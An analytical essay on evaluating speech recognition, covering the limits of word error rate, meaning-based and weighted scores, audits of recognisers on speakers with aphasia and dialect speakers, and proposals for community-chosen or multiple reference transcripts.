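Viewers may prefer captions with less text because reading every "um" takes time they could spend on the picture. Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues (2024), in *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, note that US captioning guidelines assumed a deaf or hard-of-hearing viewer who reads 140 words a minute, while ordinary speech runs at about 170. But editing can also delay captions. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, cite an experiment by Kuhn and colleagues in which deaf and hard-of-hearing users preferred word-for-word captions with a short delay to edited ones with a longer delay. This finding is a stronger argument against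 slow human editing than against software that removes an "um" almost instantly.

All of this evidence comes from people reading somebody else's words. It doesn't tell us whether the speakers would want the same things removed.

### Fitting the score to users' judgements

Supporters of one standard can admit that WER is crude and still want a single score. The obvious reform is to give more weight to the errors that bother users most. Researchers have developed this approach furthest for captions, whose users are mainly deaf and hard-of-hearing people.

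The Boston broadcaster WGBH made an early attempt. *Caption Viewer Survey* (Apone, Brooks and O'Connell, 2010) asked viewers how serious different kinds of caption error were, and WGBH used the answers to weight errors in a modified WER. The exact weights were later lost because of a patent dispute. When Arroyo Chavez and colleagues reconstructed them approximately, the weighted score correlated at 0.96 with plain WER, so the weighting had made little difference.

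Sushant Kafle and Matt Huenerfauth, at the Rochester Institute of Technology, tried to weight each error by the word it affected. In their 2016 study, 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people read passages containing real recognition errors and answered questions about the text. Each question depended on one sentence with at most one error, so the share of correct answers measured how much that error hurt understanding.

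Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions for People who are Deaf*, then built a score called Automated-Caption Evaluation (ACE). It combines two properties of an error:

- **Unpredictability (E).** A language model looks at the words on either side of the error and lists the 20 likeliest candidates for the correct word. If one candidate stands out, as "dog" does before "was barking at the mail-man", a reader can probably repair the error, and E is low. If many candidates are about equally likely, as after "the meeting is scheduled on", E is high.
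- **Distance in meaning (D).** Another model represents words as lists of numbers, with similar words close together. Writing "request" for "requested" gives a small distance, and writing "launch" for "college" a large one. For missing or added words, the length of the word serves as a rough substitute.

The impact of an error is a weighted average of the two:

I = 0.65 × E + 0.35 × D

Kafle and Huenerfauth chose 0.65 because it best predicted the comprehension results from 2016. For a sentence with N words in the reference and n errors, the score is

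ACE = (largest I in the sentence) / (log N − log n)

A higher score means a worse caption. More errors raise the score, while a longer sentence lowers it because it gives readers more context. The researchers used the largest impact rather than the average because it matched their own impression of sample sentences. Deaf readers' answers therefore determined the balance between E and D, but the researchers chose nearly everything else.

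One of their examples is a 20-word sentence about sending information to "the lead recruiter for each of those teams". In one faulty version, "lead recruiter" becomes "relief worker" and "teams" becomes "chains". Another lacks only small words such as "on", "we" and "of". Both have a WER of 25%, but the first has an ACE score of 0.65 and the second has a score of 0.28.

To test the score, the researchers showed 45 such pairs to another 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, who rated each caption on a ten-level scale from "useless" to "useful". The caption with the better ACE score was typically rated 2.5 points higher. ACE's correlation with the ratings was an impressive 0.74, against 0.11 for WER. But the comparison was unfair, because the researchers had given both captions in each pair the same WER and kept every caption's WER between about 25% and 30%, which left little chance for WER to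 correlate with the ratings.

A later version, ACE2, uses a neural network to estimate how important each word is. The training data for this line of work came from *A Corpus for Modeling Word Importance in Spoken Dialogue Transcripts* (Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2018). Two annotators, rather than a panel of deaf readers, scored more than 25,000 words from telephone conversations between 0 and 1, according to how much meaning would be lost without each word. Their scores agreed closely, with a coefficient of 0.89. In *Using BERT Embeddings to Model Word Importance in Conversational Transcripts*, Al Amin, Hassan and colleagues (2022) showed that a newer language model matched these scores better than an older one, with a correlation of 0.41 instead of 0.30. Both models were predicting the judgments of two annotators, which may or may not reflect what deaf viewers need.

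### How the improved scores did on television

Arroyo Chavez and colleagues at Gallaudet University, a university for deaf and hard-of-hearing students, compared four scores for live television captions with viewers' opinions. Their main study had 54 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants and 17 hearing ones. The captions either appeared in blocks or scrolled upwards. The correlations between scores and ratings are negative because more errors should mean lower ratings.

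| Score | Human work after the reference exists | Correlation, blocks | Correlation, scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | None | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Weighted WER | Classify each error | −0.41 | −0.52 |
| ACE | Match up sentences | −0.41 | −0.44 |
| ACE2 | Match up sentences | −0.63 | −0.53 |

ACE2 did best in both formats, though only barely with scrolling captions, and it accounted for only 28% to 40% of the variation in ratings. Each correlation is based on 36 clips, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

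The four measures left out much of what viewers cared about. Viewers complained about captions that hid the score of a match or didn't identify the speaker. The researchers had to remove speaker names before scoring because none of the measures accounts for them. In a pilot with 22 people, even professionally made captions averaged only 5.3 out of 7.

The follow-up raises a more serious problem for using one score for all systems. Thompson and colleagues collected ratings from 216 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, who watched clips with either the original television captions, most of them probably made by people, or captions from a speech recogniser. Viewers rated the two kinds about equally. WER, ACE2 and a third measure, NER, in which trained evaluators grade each error by hand, tracked the ratings of the television captions fairly well but those of the recogniser's captions much less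 well. A regulator who used any of the three to decide whether software could replace human captioners could easily get the wrong answer.

Canada has had trouble with a shared caption standard. It required broadcasters' captions to reach a set accuracy against a verbatim transcript, but broadcasters told the regulator, the CRTC, that every English-language broadcaster had missed the target. According to Arroyo Chavez and colleagues, Canada withdrew the rule in 2016 and switched to a version of NER.

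### Scoring meaning instead of words

ACE still starts from individual errors. SemDist, a more radical reform, compares whole sentences. A language model turns the complete reference and output into two lists of numbers, and the score is the distance between them. In *Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric*, Kim, Le and colleagues (2021) tested SemDist at Meta on two collections of human judgements of transcripts, one of 71,000 and the other of 36,000. It matched the judgements better than WER did.

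An earlier paper, *Semantic Distance* (2021), compared two sets of transcripts that both had a WER of 7.44%. One set had a clearly worse SemDist score, and software that picks out names scored 0.59 on it, compared with 0.75 on the other. WER did not reflect this difference, which would matter to anyone asking a voice assistant to call a particular person.

For transcripts of disfluent or dialect speech, however, a score based on meaning would probably treat "I, I um think we should go" and "I think we should go" as almost equivalent, and likewise "he a pastor" and "he's a pastor". This suits people who think such differences shouldn't count as errors. But a speaker may want the repetition kept or the grammar left alone, and because that preference is about form, the score would hardly reflect whether the system had respected it.

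### Adding a second evaluation

Any single number hides a choice of this kind. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the Open ASR Leaderboard, arguing that an average over unrelated test sets may not describe any situation in which people use a recogniser, and that it favours organisations with the resources to optimise for many tests at once. The maintainers accept part of this. Hugging Face says that no single model is best for every purpose, and visitors can sort the ranking by individual test set, though they can choose only among the tests and cleaning rules on offer.

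Teleki and colleagues, a group of 23 that includes the leader of the 2020 audit and two researchers from the 2024 caption study, want developers to pair every aggregate score with at least one evaluation in which affected communities decide what evidence matters, what counts as success and how to interpret the results. This evaluation could be a close study of a few users chosen to differ from one another. A supporter of one standard could accept the proposal because it keeps the common score.

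The paper offers what it calls sketches and gives no budget, but the 2024 caption study allows a rough estimate of the cost. That study paid participants $25 for an hour, or $1,775 for 71 people. Repeating it for each of the leaderboard's 86 systems would cost about $153,000 and take about 6,100 hours of participants' time. Staff would cost extra. The Gallaudet team needed people fluent in American Sign Language, as well as three researchers to analyse the comments. As new systems arrived, the same small communities would have to keep supplying volunteers.

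It would be much cheaper to have a community define a test once and let a program apply it to every system. For instance, people who stutter could write a labelling guide that paid annotators use to make new references. Developers would eventually fit their models to this test too, so it would need fresh recordings from time to time. The test would also miss problems that appear only when people use a system.

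The other drawback is a less clear result. If one recogniser has the lowest average WER and another does best on the test that people who stutter designed, a buyer has to decide which result matters more, and each vendor can advertise the result that favours it. The leaderboard could limit this by showing both results for every system.

As a modest first step, Srivastav and colleagues have already suggested separating tasks that require verbatim transcripts from those that don't. Four of the eight test sets in the main English ranking have references that keep at least some disfluencies, so some of the material for the verbatim tasks exists. The maintainers would still have to decide which disfluencies a verbatim transcript should contain, or ask the people who produce most of them.

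## The case for standards set by the people affected

Some researchers argue that if a system transcribes a community's speech, that community should choose the reference transcript, or at least the rules for cleaning it up. In the most developed example, Mei and colleagues audited six speech recognisers. They asked people with aphasia how they wanted their speech to appear in writing and based the scoring on their answers.

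### Why the speakers should decide

One reason is that errors harm the speakers, not the people who choose the benchmark. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reported that recognition errors can carry over into hiring, grading and clinical records. An applicant whose interview answers are garbled may lose a job without learning why. Teleki and colleagues cite research in which transcription errors lowered people's opinion of both the speaker and what the speaker had said. People with aphasia often have no easy alternative to speaking, because the disorder frequently makes writing and typing hard as well.

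Speakers also know about harms that a standard score can hide. In tonal languages, for example, pitch can distinguish words that otherwise sound alike. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a separate Tone Error Rate for such languages, because word error rate (WER) counts tone mistakes together with all others. A developer who doesn't speak the language can't tell from the WER that a system keeps getting tones wrong, but a speaker reading the output could.

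Supporters also argue that people have a claim to decide how others represent them. The disability-rights slogan "nothing about us without us", which James Charlton used as the title of a 1998 book, means that disabled people should take part in decisions that concern them. Mei and colleagues apply the slogan to transcripts and propose treating the style a community prefers as the ground truth. Choi and Choi likewise want recognisers to respect "speaker autonomy". On this view, the sender's wishes, rather than an expert's judgment, determine whether "um" belongs in a text message.

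These arguments justify different amounts of authority. Being harmed by errors gives people a strong claim to be heard, but some of the harm also falls on doctors and employers who rely on a faulty transcript. People who know about hidden harms can provide valuable evidence, but a researcher can listen to them and still make the decision. Only speakers' claim over how they are represented gives them a right to decide, and it mostly covers matters of form, since no preference can make a misheard drug name correct. The claim is also weaker when other people depend on the exact words, as a court does with testimony.

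### Six recognisers and people with aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. People with fluent aphasia speak in sentences, but some of their words are wrong or invented. People with non-fluent aphasia struggle to get words out and speak in short phrases. People with either type may know exactly what they want to say.

Mei and colleagues used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews in which people retell stories and describe pictures. They cut the interviews into 4,342 segments from 321 people with aphasia and 1,843 segments from 216 people without it. They ran every segment through services from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI.

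To find out what speakers wanted, the team approached a group at Boston University that holds weekly sessions for people with aphasia. The researchers first took a course in supported conversation, a method for communicating with people with aphasia and making sure their consent is meaningful. Seven members of the group answered an online survey. Six of them also compared five versions of one sentence, each cleaned to a different degree. All six chose the most heavily cleaned version, saying it came closest to what the speaker had meant. The researchers therefore used that level of cleaning for their main results.

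All six services made more errors on the speech of people with aphasia than on the control group's, with a reported gap of 6 to 10 percentage points. Rev AI did best, with a word error rate of 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the control group. Microsoft was among the worst, at 17% and 9%.

When the researchers matched segments on the speaker's age, gender, race and education, the background noise and the number of words, the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points but remained statistically significant for every service. Some of the original gap therefore reflects other differences between the groups. But matching on the number of words probably removes some of the effect of aphasia itself, since difficulty producing words is part of the disorder. Segments from speakers with aphasia averaged 27 words, against 100 in the control group, and the matched sample contained a larger share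 of people with the mildest type. The researchers also dropped every segment with an unintelligible word, which probably removed some of the speech that is hardest to transcribe. The matched figures are therefore likely to be too low for people with severe aphasia.

Two of the services did far worse with their default models. Microsoft's stopped transcribing when a speaker paused for a long time and had an error rate of 79%, while Google's often returned nothing and had an error rate of 57%. The researchers therefore switched to other models from the same companies. This was fair to the companies, but a customer with aphasia who did not know about the other models would have got the bad transcripts.

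The team collected its transcripts in October 2023, and Google has since replaced the model they tested, so the figures don't show which service is best now. Recognisers still had trouble with aphasia in 2025. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites a benchmark from that year of four systems, in which the best had a median WER of about 21% and all four underrepresented verbs. That benchmark used different recordings and methods, so its figure can't show whether recognisers have improved.

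### What the cleaning levels changed

The survey's sample sentence came from a speaker with aphasia who first said "H- h- he he wanted to, they were um, ball" and then managed "they were having a ball". The audit removed more from such sentences at each level. The error rates below, which are for speakers with aphasia, are higher than the 12% and 17% above because they average the WER of each recording, which gives short and difficult recordings more weight.

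| Removed from output and reference | Sample sentence | Average WER of the six services | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | As spoken | 58% | 32%, 78% |
| Fillers | H- h- he he wanted to, they were ball, they were having a ball | 25% | 20%, 30% |
| Fillers and word fragments | He he wanted to, they were ball, they were having a ball | 23% | 18%, 27% |
| Also repeated words | He wanted to, they were ball, they were having a ball | 23% | 19%, 26% |
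| Also repeated phrases | He wanted to, they were having a ball | 23% | 19%, 26% |

(The published version of the second row also lacks one "he", apparently by mistake, since the word returns in the next row.)

In Mei and colleagues' figures, average error rates are roughly within 2 points of each other only at the levels where fillers have been removed, although they report this for all the levels. Leaving the text uncleaned more than doubles the average, which fillers alone can hardly explain. Rev AI's error rate on the control group's speech rose from 10% to 42%, and about a third of the words would have to be fillers to cause that increase. The uncleaned comparison probably also counted differences in punctuation, capital letters or other formatting as errors.

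The researchers' tables contradict their main example of how cleaning can change a ranking, which is that Whisper falls behind Amazon's service when the cleaning is extensive. With the most extensive cleaning, Whisper was slightly ahead, at 23% against 24%. Amazon had a significant lead only when the researchers removed fillers alone.

Other reversals in the tables are more reliable. Microsoft beat AssemblyAI by about 2 points with only fillers removed and lost by about 2 points at the level the survey respondents chose. Rev AI had a larger reversal, from worst on uncleaned text to best at every other level, but this may have little to do with speech recognition. Its transcripts came with speaker labels and time stamps, which would count as extra words if nobody removed them.

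The finding that recognisers serve people with aphasia worse doesn't depend on the cleaning level. Before matching, all six services had error rates at least 8 points higher for speakers with aphasia than for the control group at every level beyond the uncleaned text. An auditor who hadn't asked anyone about cleaning would have reached the same conclusion. The respondents' choice of cleaning level matters more to a buyer choosing between services with similar scores.

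### What six answers can support

All six respondents preferred the cleanest version. If only 60% of people with aphasia shared that preference, six people picked at random would all choose it about 5% of the time (0.6 to the sixth power). Had the respondents been a random sample, even six answers would make it fairly safe to conclude that most people with aphasia agree with them.

But the participants all belonged to one university-linked group that meets weekly to talk about research, therapy and technology, so they were not a random sample. Five of the seven survey respondents used speech recognition often or frequently. They could also complete an online survey, which somebody with severe aphasia might not manage. Mei and colleagues defend the small number by citing similar studies with 10 to 13 interviewees and the rarity of aphasia, which they put at 0.06% of the population. That would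 still be about 200,000 people in the United States. They are also running a larger interview study, which should be more informative.

The limited range of options is another problem. All six respondents chose the end of the scale, so their answers show which direction they preferred but not how far they would have gone. The version at that end, "He wanted to, they were having a ball", still contains a false start. They might have liked "They were having a ball" even better, but it wasn't an option.

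The survey question also left out how to handle wrong words, a choice that matters a great deal in aphasia. AphasiaBank's transcribers often record both the word a speaker said and the word they were aiming for. The audit kept the spoken word in its reference if ordinary spelling could represent it, including inventions such as "wizardess". A person who wants a transcript of what they meant might prefer the intended word, but they might also object strongly to a machine guessing it. The most cleaned version in the audit is only partly an intended-speech transcript, because it removes disfluencies but keeps the substituted words.

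I think the six answers are enough to reject the idea that everyone with aphasia wants a verbatim transcript, and they are a reasonable starting point for a default. They can't show what most people with aphasia want, or what they want in every situation. The respondents themselves were open to transcripts with less cleanup for tracking progress in speech therapy.

### When speakers choose what companies already offer

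The respondents' choice was close to what several services already produced. According to the audit's account of the sample sentence, three of the six removed repeated words as well as fillers and fragments, and three sometimes removed repeated phrases. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation software, describes newer products that go further, with clean-up settings that deliberately remove fillers, repeats and self-corrections. In that study, a clean-up setting was clearly the best only when the researchers compared its output with the message the user had meant to write, and not when they compared it with what the user had said.

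This overlap makes the audit a weak test of whether communities should set the standard. If speakers and companies want nearly the same thing, letting speakers decide changes little, and the audit can't show what would happen if they disagreed. The answers may also reflect what speakers are used to. People who often use speech recognition have seen many tidy transcripts and may have come to think of them as normal.

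Still, the answers were useful because nobody could have been sure of them in advance. Teleki and colleagues contrast the audit with work on stuttering which found that fluent transcripts can erase a speaker's identity as a person who stutters. An advocate who extended that finding to aphasia might have demanded verbatim transcripts for people who, in this group at least, did not want them, so consultation can correct a community's allies as well as companies. The preference for clean text also appears outside aphasia. In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026), people who stutter generally rated intended-speech transcripts as more useful than verbatim ones.

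The audit also weakens a practical objection to consultation, that adopting a community's standard would make a company's scores look bad. Mei and colleagues found that for half of the services, removing repeated words as well as fillers and fragments made no significant difference to WER. The companies behind those services could adopt the respondents' preferred cleaning without looking worse. A group that wanted every "um" kept would be asking for more, since most of the services would have to change what they produce.

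### Stakeholder-driven auditing

The five researchers who conducted the aphasia audit think consultation should become a normal part of testing. They made the general case in *The case for stakeholder-driven AI auditing in automatic speech recognition* (Sloane, Schellmann and colleagues, March 2026), a two-page article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and set out a method in the longer audit paper.

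In a standard audit, experts pick one set of cleaning rules, compare two broad groups and report the WER. Under the proposed method, auditors first ask the community what it wants from a transcript and use the answer to set the cleaning rules for their main results. They then repeat the scoring at other cleaning levels to see whether the conclusions hold. This avoids much of the conflict with a shared standard. In the aphasia audit, people with aphasia chose the rules, and the scores remained comparable because the same rules applied to all six services and to both groups of speakers.

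Auditors should also break down results within the community. In the aphasia audit, the average WER was 13% for people with fluent aphasia and 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia, compared with 7% for the control group. Whisper ranked third of the six services for people with the mildest type of aphasia and last for those with global aphasia, the most severe type. Only 12 speakers had global aphasia, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but a person with severe aphasia still shouldn't choose a service by its overall average.

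The method also calls for several measures, because some dangerous errors barely affect WER. Whisper sometimes hallucinates, meaning it invents text that nobody said. In an earlier study that Mei and colleagues cite, a speaker mentioned having had a viral illness, and Whisper added a treatment with "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". An invented sentence adds little to the WER of a long recording, but in a medical record it could mislead a doctor. In the aphasia audit, the researchers confirmed hallucinations in 56 of Whisper's transcripts, 53 of them from speakers with aphasia, and found none in the other services' transcripts. They checked only about a fifth of the recordings by hand, chosen because their scores looked suspicious, so the true number may be higher.

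All the participants said they were concerned when the researchers showed them examples of hallucinations. This is weaker evidence than the count, because most people shown a machine inventing medical treatments would be concerned, but it does support reporting hallucinations separately. The concern is also realistic, since a medical transcription tool built on Whisper had processed more than 7 million doctor's visits, according to an Associated Press investigation that the audit paper cites.

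The participants had less influence than the audit paper's term "community-driven" might suggest. They chose the cleaning level from a list, while the researchers chose the services, the subgroups and the measures. An audit in which people with aphasia also decided which errors to count would be closer to the principle of "nothing about us without us".

The term "stakeholder-driven" in the *Nature Machine Intelligence* title points to a wider group than the speakers. In their preprint of the audit, *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2025) note that clinicians and lawyers may have distinct preferences, and ask whose should be the basis for the ground truth. A doctor diagnosing aphasia may need exactly the repetitions that a patient wants removed, so consulting both as stakeholders doesn't settle which reference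 to use.

Patients and clinicians can want different things from medical scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, propose auditing these scribes much as medical devices are monitored after they go on sale, with research into what both patients and medical staff need. A patient might want hesitations left out of the notes, while a neurologist might want them in. Patients' claim over how they are represented supports leaving hesitations out, but patients also have an interest in a correct diagnosis. I think it makes most sense for clinicians to say which details they need and for patients to decide how the rest of their speech appears.

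### Effort and emotional cost

*This Wasn't Made for Me*, by Siyu Liang and Alicia Beckford Wassink, examines what people go through to get a transcript, rather than the finished transcript discussed so far. Between July 2023 and August 2025, their team surveyed or interviewed 215 people in four parts of the United States: mainly African Americans in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Hispanic and Black Caribbean speakers in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson. A Black community advisory board in Seattle commented on the questionnaire before the researchers used it.

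When a system failed to understand them, 83% of participants repeated themselves. At the three sites where the questionnaire listed more detailed options, 73% spoke louder, 71% slowed down, 67% enunciated more and 60% changed their words. One Gulf Coast participant said of Siri, "I put on my white voice when I use it." A participant in Tucson described thinking far more about how they were talking than they would in daily life.

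Word error rate (WER) can entirely miss the work people do to make themselves understood by a speech recogniser. Suppose a recogniser gets 25% of a woman's words wrong when she talks as she does at home and 10% wrong when she imitates a newsreader. If she learns to do the imitation every time, a company that measures WER on her recordings will see the rate fall from 25% to 10%. The recogniser hasn't improved, but the change in how she speaks is recorded as better performance by the system.

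Participants also described emotional harm. More than half (54%) reported feeling excluded because of their culture, ethnicity or race, and 27% felt self-conscious about their speech. A participant in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Many understood that developers had not built the system with them in mind but still blamed themselves. One person in Tucson said their first thought was always about what they were doing wrong, never that the machine might need fixing.

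Satisfaction ratings are hard to trust when people blame themselves for a system's failures, because they may still give the system a decent rating. In the aphasia survey, five of seven respondents said that speech recognition worked "moderately well" for them, which surprised the researchers. The respondents may have been right about the services they used, or they may have expected little or blamed their aphasia for errors that a better recogniser would have avoided.

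Liang and Wassink's team recruited through community groups, universities, flyers and online advertisements, so the percentages describe the participants and not whole dialect communities. The study also had no comparison group of Mainstream US English speakers, who repeat themselves to voice assistants too, so it isn't clear how much of the 83% is due to dialect. The personal accounts are better evidence on this point, because few speakers of Mainstream US English would need a "white voice" to make a phone call.

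Half of the participants chose "stop using technology" as a way of coping with failures, which Liang and Wassink interpret as complete abandonment. But all the participants had said that they regularly used voice technology, so many of them probably meant that they gave up on a particular occasion or stopped using a particular product.

*This Wasn't Made for Me* argues for including effort and emotional toll in evaluations but does not score them. Effort looks easier to measure than emotional toll. Testers could give people everyday tasks, such as calling a friend or dictating a message, and count how many attempts each task takes and how often people give up and do it by hand. They could also record the same people speaking naturally and then speaking as they normally do to a machine, and report the word error rate for both. The difference would show how much the system depends on users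 changing their speech.

Emotional harm is harder to score, because the same mistake can embarrass one person and amuse another. A company could also improve its results by making the assistant apologise more nicely without making it mishear people less often. Testers could still ask participants after each task how self-conscious they felt and whom they blamed for the errors, and publish the answers beside the error rates. Speakers of Mainstream US English would have to do the same tasks, so that testers could separate the burden of speaking a particular dialect from the ordinary annoyance of talking to a machine.

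## The case for several standards and user choice

When a community chooses its own reference transcript, all its members still share a single reference. The people with aphasia surveyed by Mei and colleagues all picked the cleanest text offered, but they were open to a less tidy version for tracking their speech therapy. Some researchers conclude that no single transcript is right, even one chosen by a community. They want testers to score systems against several references and users to choose the kind of transcript a system produces.

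### Reference monism and epistemic injustice

In *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, Choi, Teleki and colleagues (2026) make the philosophical case. They start from the fact that a transcriber always follows some convention. Some professional transcripts are verbatim, while others are clean, with disfluencies removed. Legal transcripts keep hedges such as "I think", which can matter as evidence, but change "I was go- going" to "I was going". Which words count as errors in a machine transcript therefore depends on the convention. Choi, Teleki and colleagues call enforcing one convention as the ground truth "reference monism".

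In their notation, x is a recording, p is a convention, and r^(p)(x) is the transcript that a trained person following p would write. If P is the set of legitimate conventions, the legitimate references for the recording are

R(x; P) = { r^(p)(x) : p in P }

For the speaker in the earlier example, R contains both "I, I um think we should go" and "I think we should go". A benchmark maker who keeps only one of them decides which counts as correct before anyone tests a system.

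Choi and colleagues argue that this choice wrongs some speakers. They take the term epistemic injustice from a 2007 book by the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who used it for wrongs done to people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, prejudice makes listeners believe someone less than they should. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make sense of their own experience because their society lacks the concepts for it. Fricker's main example is sexual harassment before the 1970s, when women experienced it but had no shared name for it. Another philosopher, Goetze, added cases in which a group understands its own experience but outsiders lack the concepts.

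Choi and colleagues think that speakers with aphasia are in Goetze's situation. Their hesitations and sound errors carry information about the disorder, and specialists have conventions for transcribing them. A clean reference transcript leaves out these hesitations and errors, so if a recogniser keeps the hesitations, the scoring program counts them as mistakes.

### What a single reference costs

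To measure the effect, the team used about nine hours of AphasiaBank interviews with 30 people with aphasia and 29 people without it. Transcribers at Rev wrote a verbatim, a clean and a legal reference for each recording. The same output from Rev's older recogniser, set to verbatim, had a WER of 9.81% against the verbatim reference, 10.46% against the legal one and 17.38% against the clean one. Insertions alone rose from about 2% against the verbatim reference to 12% against the clean one.

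One proposal is therefore to report a WER-Range, the lowest and highest WER across the legitimate conventions, which here is [9.81%, 17.38%]. The proposal uses a range instead of a plain average because an average would hide how much the score depends on the convention. A system that ranges from 10% to 14% can have the same average as one that ranges from 5% to 19%.

The range alone doesn't help a buyer much. Rev's recogniser ranged from 9.04% to 16.18% in clean mode and almost the same in verbatim mode, although the two modes produce opposite kinds of transcript. The paper also suggests listing each score with the name of its convention, which is more useful and takes no extra work.

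Their other measure, the Epistemic Injustice Distance (EID), compares the convention a benchmark enforces, p*, with the one that suits the output best. For a system with output h(x) and a group of speakers g,

EID = average over g's recordings of [ WER(h(x), r^(p*)(x)) − lowest WER(h(x), r^(p)(x)) for any p in P ]

Suppose a benchmark enforces the clean reference and a company submits Rev's verbatim output. For people with non-fluent aphasia, WER is 30.44% against the clean reference and 17.53% against the verbatim one, which gives an EID of 12.91 points. For the control group the figures are 8.76% and 4.03%, so the EID is 4.73 points. The clean reference thus costs people with non-fluent aphasia 8.18 points more than it costs the control group, and the authors treat this difference as a measure of injustice. (They calculated it from group averages, whereas their definition picks the best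 reference for each recording. The EIDs by that definition would be at least as large.)

The results look different when the same recogniser produces clean text. The error rates in the last row below are derived from the paper's other figures.

| Rev's output | Reference | Control group | Non-fluent aphasia | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Verbatim | 4.0% | 17.5% | 13.5 |
| Verbatim | Clean | 8.8% | 30.4% | 21.7 |
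| Clean | Verbatim | 8.3% | 28.1% | 19.8 |
| Clean | Clean | 4.6% | 15.3% | 10.7 |

When the output is clean, a verbatim reference widens the gap by 9.1 points. Disfluent speech contains more words that the verbatim and clean conventions treat differently, so a mismatch between the two does more harm to the scores for people with aphasia. Other mismatches can affect the control group more. When Rev's newer recogniser produced legal transcripts and the reference was clean, the EID was 4.9 points for the control group and 3.5 for people with non-fluent aphasia. These results are a good reason to match references to outputs, but they don't show that clean references are unfair to speakers with aphasia. Most services in the aphasia audit removed fillers by default, and a verbatim reference would harm their scores more than a clean one.

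A large gap also remains in every row, so no convention on this list would remove it. WER is 10.7 points higher for people with non-fluent aphasia even when clean output is scored against the clean reference. Only 12 speakers had non-fluent aphasia, and the authors give no margins of error, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

The paper needs more argument to show that a bad score is an injustice. A high WER counts against the recogniser rather than the speaker, and critics of the industry have used high error rates to demand improvements. The harm is more likely to be indirect. If every benchmark uses clean references, companies have little reason to build a good verbatim recogniser, and the clinicians and speakers who need one won't have it.

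Rev also has an interest in the conclusion, since it sells a choice of verbatim, clean and legal transcripts. One author works at Rev, the lead author did part of the research during an internship there, and Rev's transcribers wrote the reference transcripts. These ties make the study a poor test of Rev against Whisper, but they matter less for the table, which compares two modes of one recogniser.

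### Which conventions are legitimate

An evaluation that accepts several references needs to limit which ones count, because a vendor could otherwise write a reference to fit its own output. Choi and colleagues accept a convention only if it appears in professional guidelines, annotation manuals or similar standards, serves an identifiable purpose, and was not designed after the fact to raise or lower a particular system's score.

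Requiring institutional recognition works against the people the argument is meant to help. Court reporters have a national association with published guidelines, and speech researchers have detailed manuals, but a support group for people with aphasia is unlikely to have either. Some languages and dialects have no standard written form, and *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* mentions them as cases where the idea of one correct transcript is disputed. The paper concedes that recognised conventions often come from researchers who study a community rather than from its members. It says that a fully just system would add conventions made by or with the community, but its own calculations include none.

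The conditions about purpose and timing would probably be enough on their own. If a group wrote down its rules before the test, explained their purpose, and showed that two transcribers could apply them consistently, its convention would be as usable as a court reporter's, even if no institution had adopted it.

The reliance on institutions also helps explain why the paper is hard to reconcile with the aphasia survey, although Anna Choi was a lead author of both. The paper treats verbatim clinical transcription as the convention that best represents people with aphasia. But clinicians and researchers developed that convention to study and diagnose the disorder, and the speakers in the survey chose clean text. Calling the clean reference an injustice to these speakers replaces their preference with that of specialists.

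Choi and colleagues have a possible reply, because they separate what a system should write from how testers should score it. They say a recogniser may give users clean text while testers evaluate it against several conventions. This removes the outright contradiction, since a person can want tidy messages and still want to know how well the recogniser handles everything they said.

It doesn't remove all of the tension, because a reference transcript defines what the system should have written. In the table, Rev's clean mode has a WER of 28.1% for people with non-fluent aphasia against a verbatim reference. Much of that error is disfluencies the recogniser left out, as the survey respondents wanted. It would be fairer to score a system against the style its users chose for a given purpose, and to publish the other scores for people with other purposes.

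### When the reference decides the winner

The choice of reference transcript can also change which company's speech recogniser scores better. In *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) at Rev tested recognisers on 16 hours of podcasts, each with one verbatim and one lightly edited human transcript. Rev's verbatim mode had a lower error rate than OpenAI's service on the verbatim transcripts (8.0% against 11.2%) but a higher one on the edited transcripts (12.3% against 9.6%). When the researchers let each stretch of output match whichever transcript it fitted better, the two services were practically level, at 5.43% and 5.45%.

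A buyer with only one set of transcripts would have concluded that one service was clearly better, when the two differed mostly in style. The very low error rates need some caution, though, because accepting either transcript should never raise the error rate, and the program may accept a mixture of the two styles that no person would write. The researchers therefore also counted errors only where both transcripts agreed, and the two services were again almost equal.

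Writing extra references costs money. *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026) traces the use of several references back through work on dialectal Arabic, Japanese and English, and identifies the cost of collecting them as an obstacle. Choi and colleagues argue that a benchmark maker pays once and everybody can reuse the result. They also suggest using simple rules to derive the other versions from a careful verbatim transcript. The podcast study by McNamara and colleagues casts doubt on this method. They used rules to remove fillers, repetitions and phrases such as "you know", but the rules missed longer repetitions, and OpenAI's output still appeared to omit more words when compared with the resulting transcript than with the one edited by a person.

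It takes less work to mark the acceptable options inside a single transcript. In *asr_eval* (2026), a set of scoring tools, an annotator puts alternatives in curly brackets. For example, "we're {going to|gonna} win" allows either form, and "{um}" makes the filler optional. This suits small variations in spelling and wording, but the annotator still decides which ones to allow.

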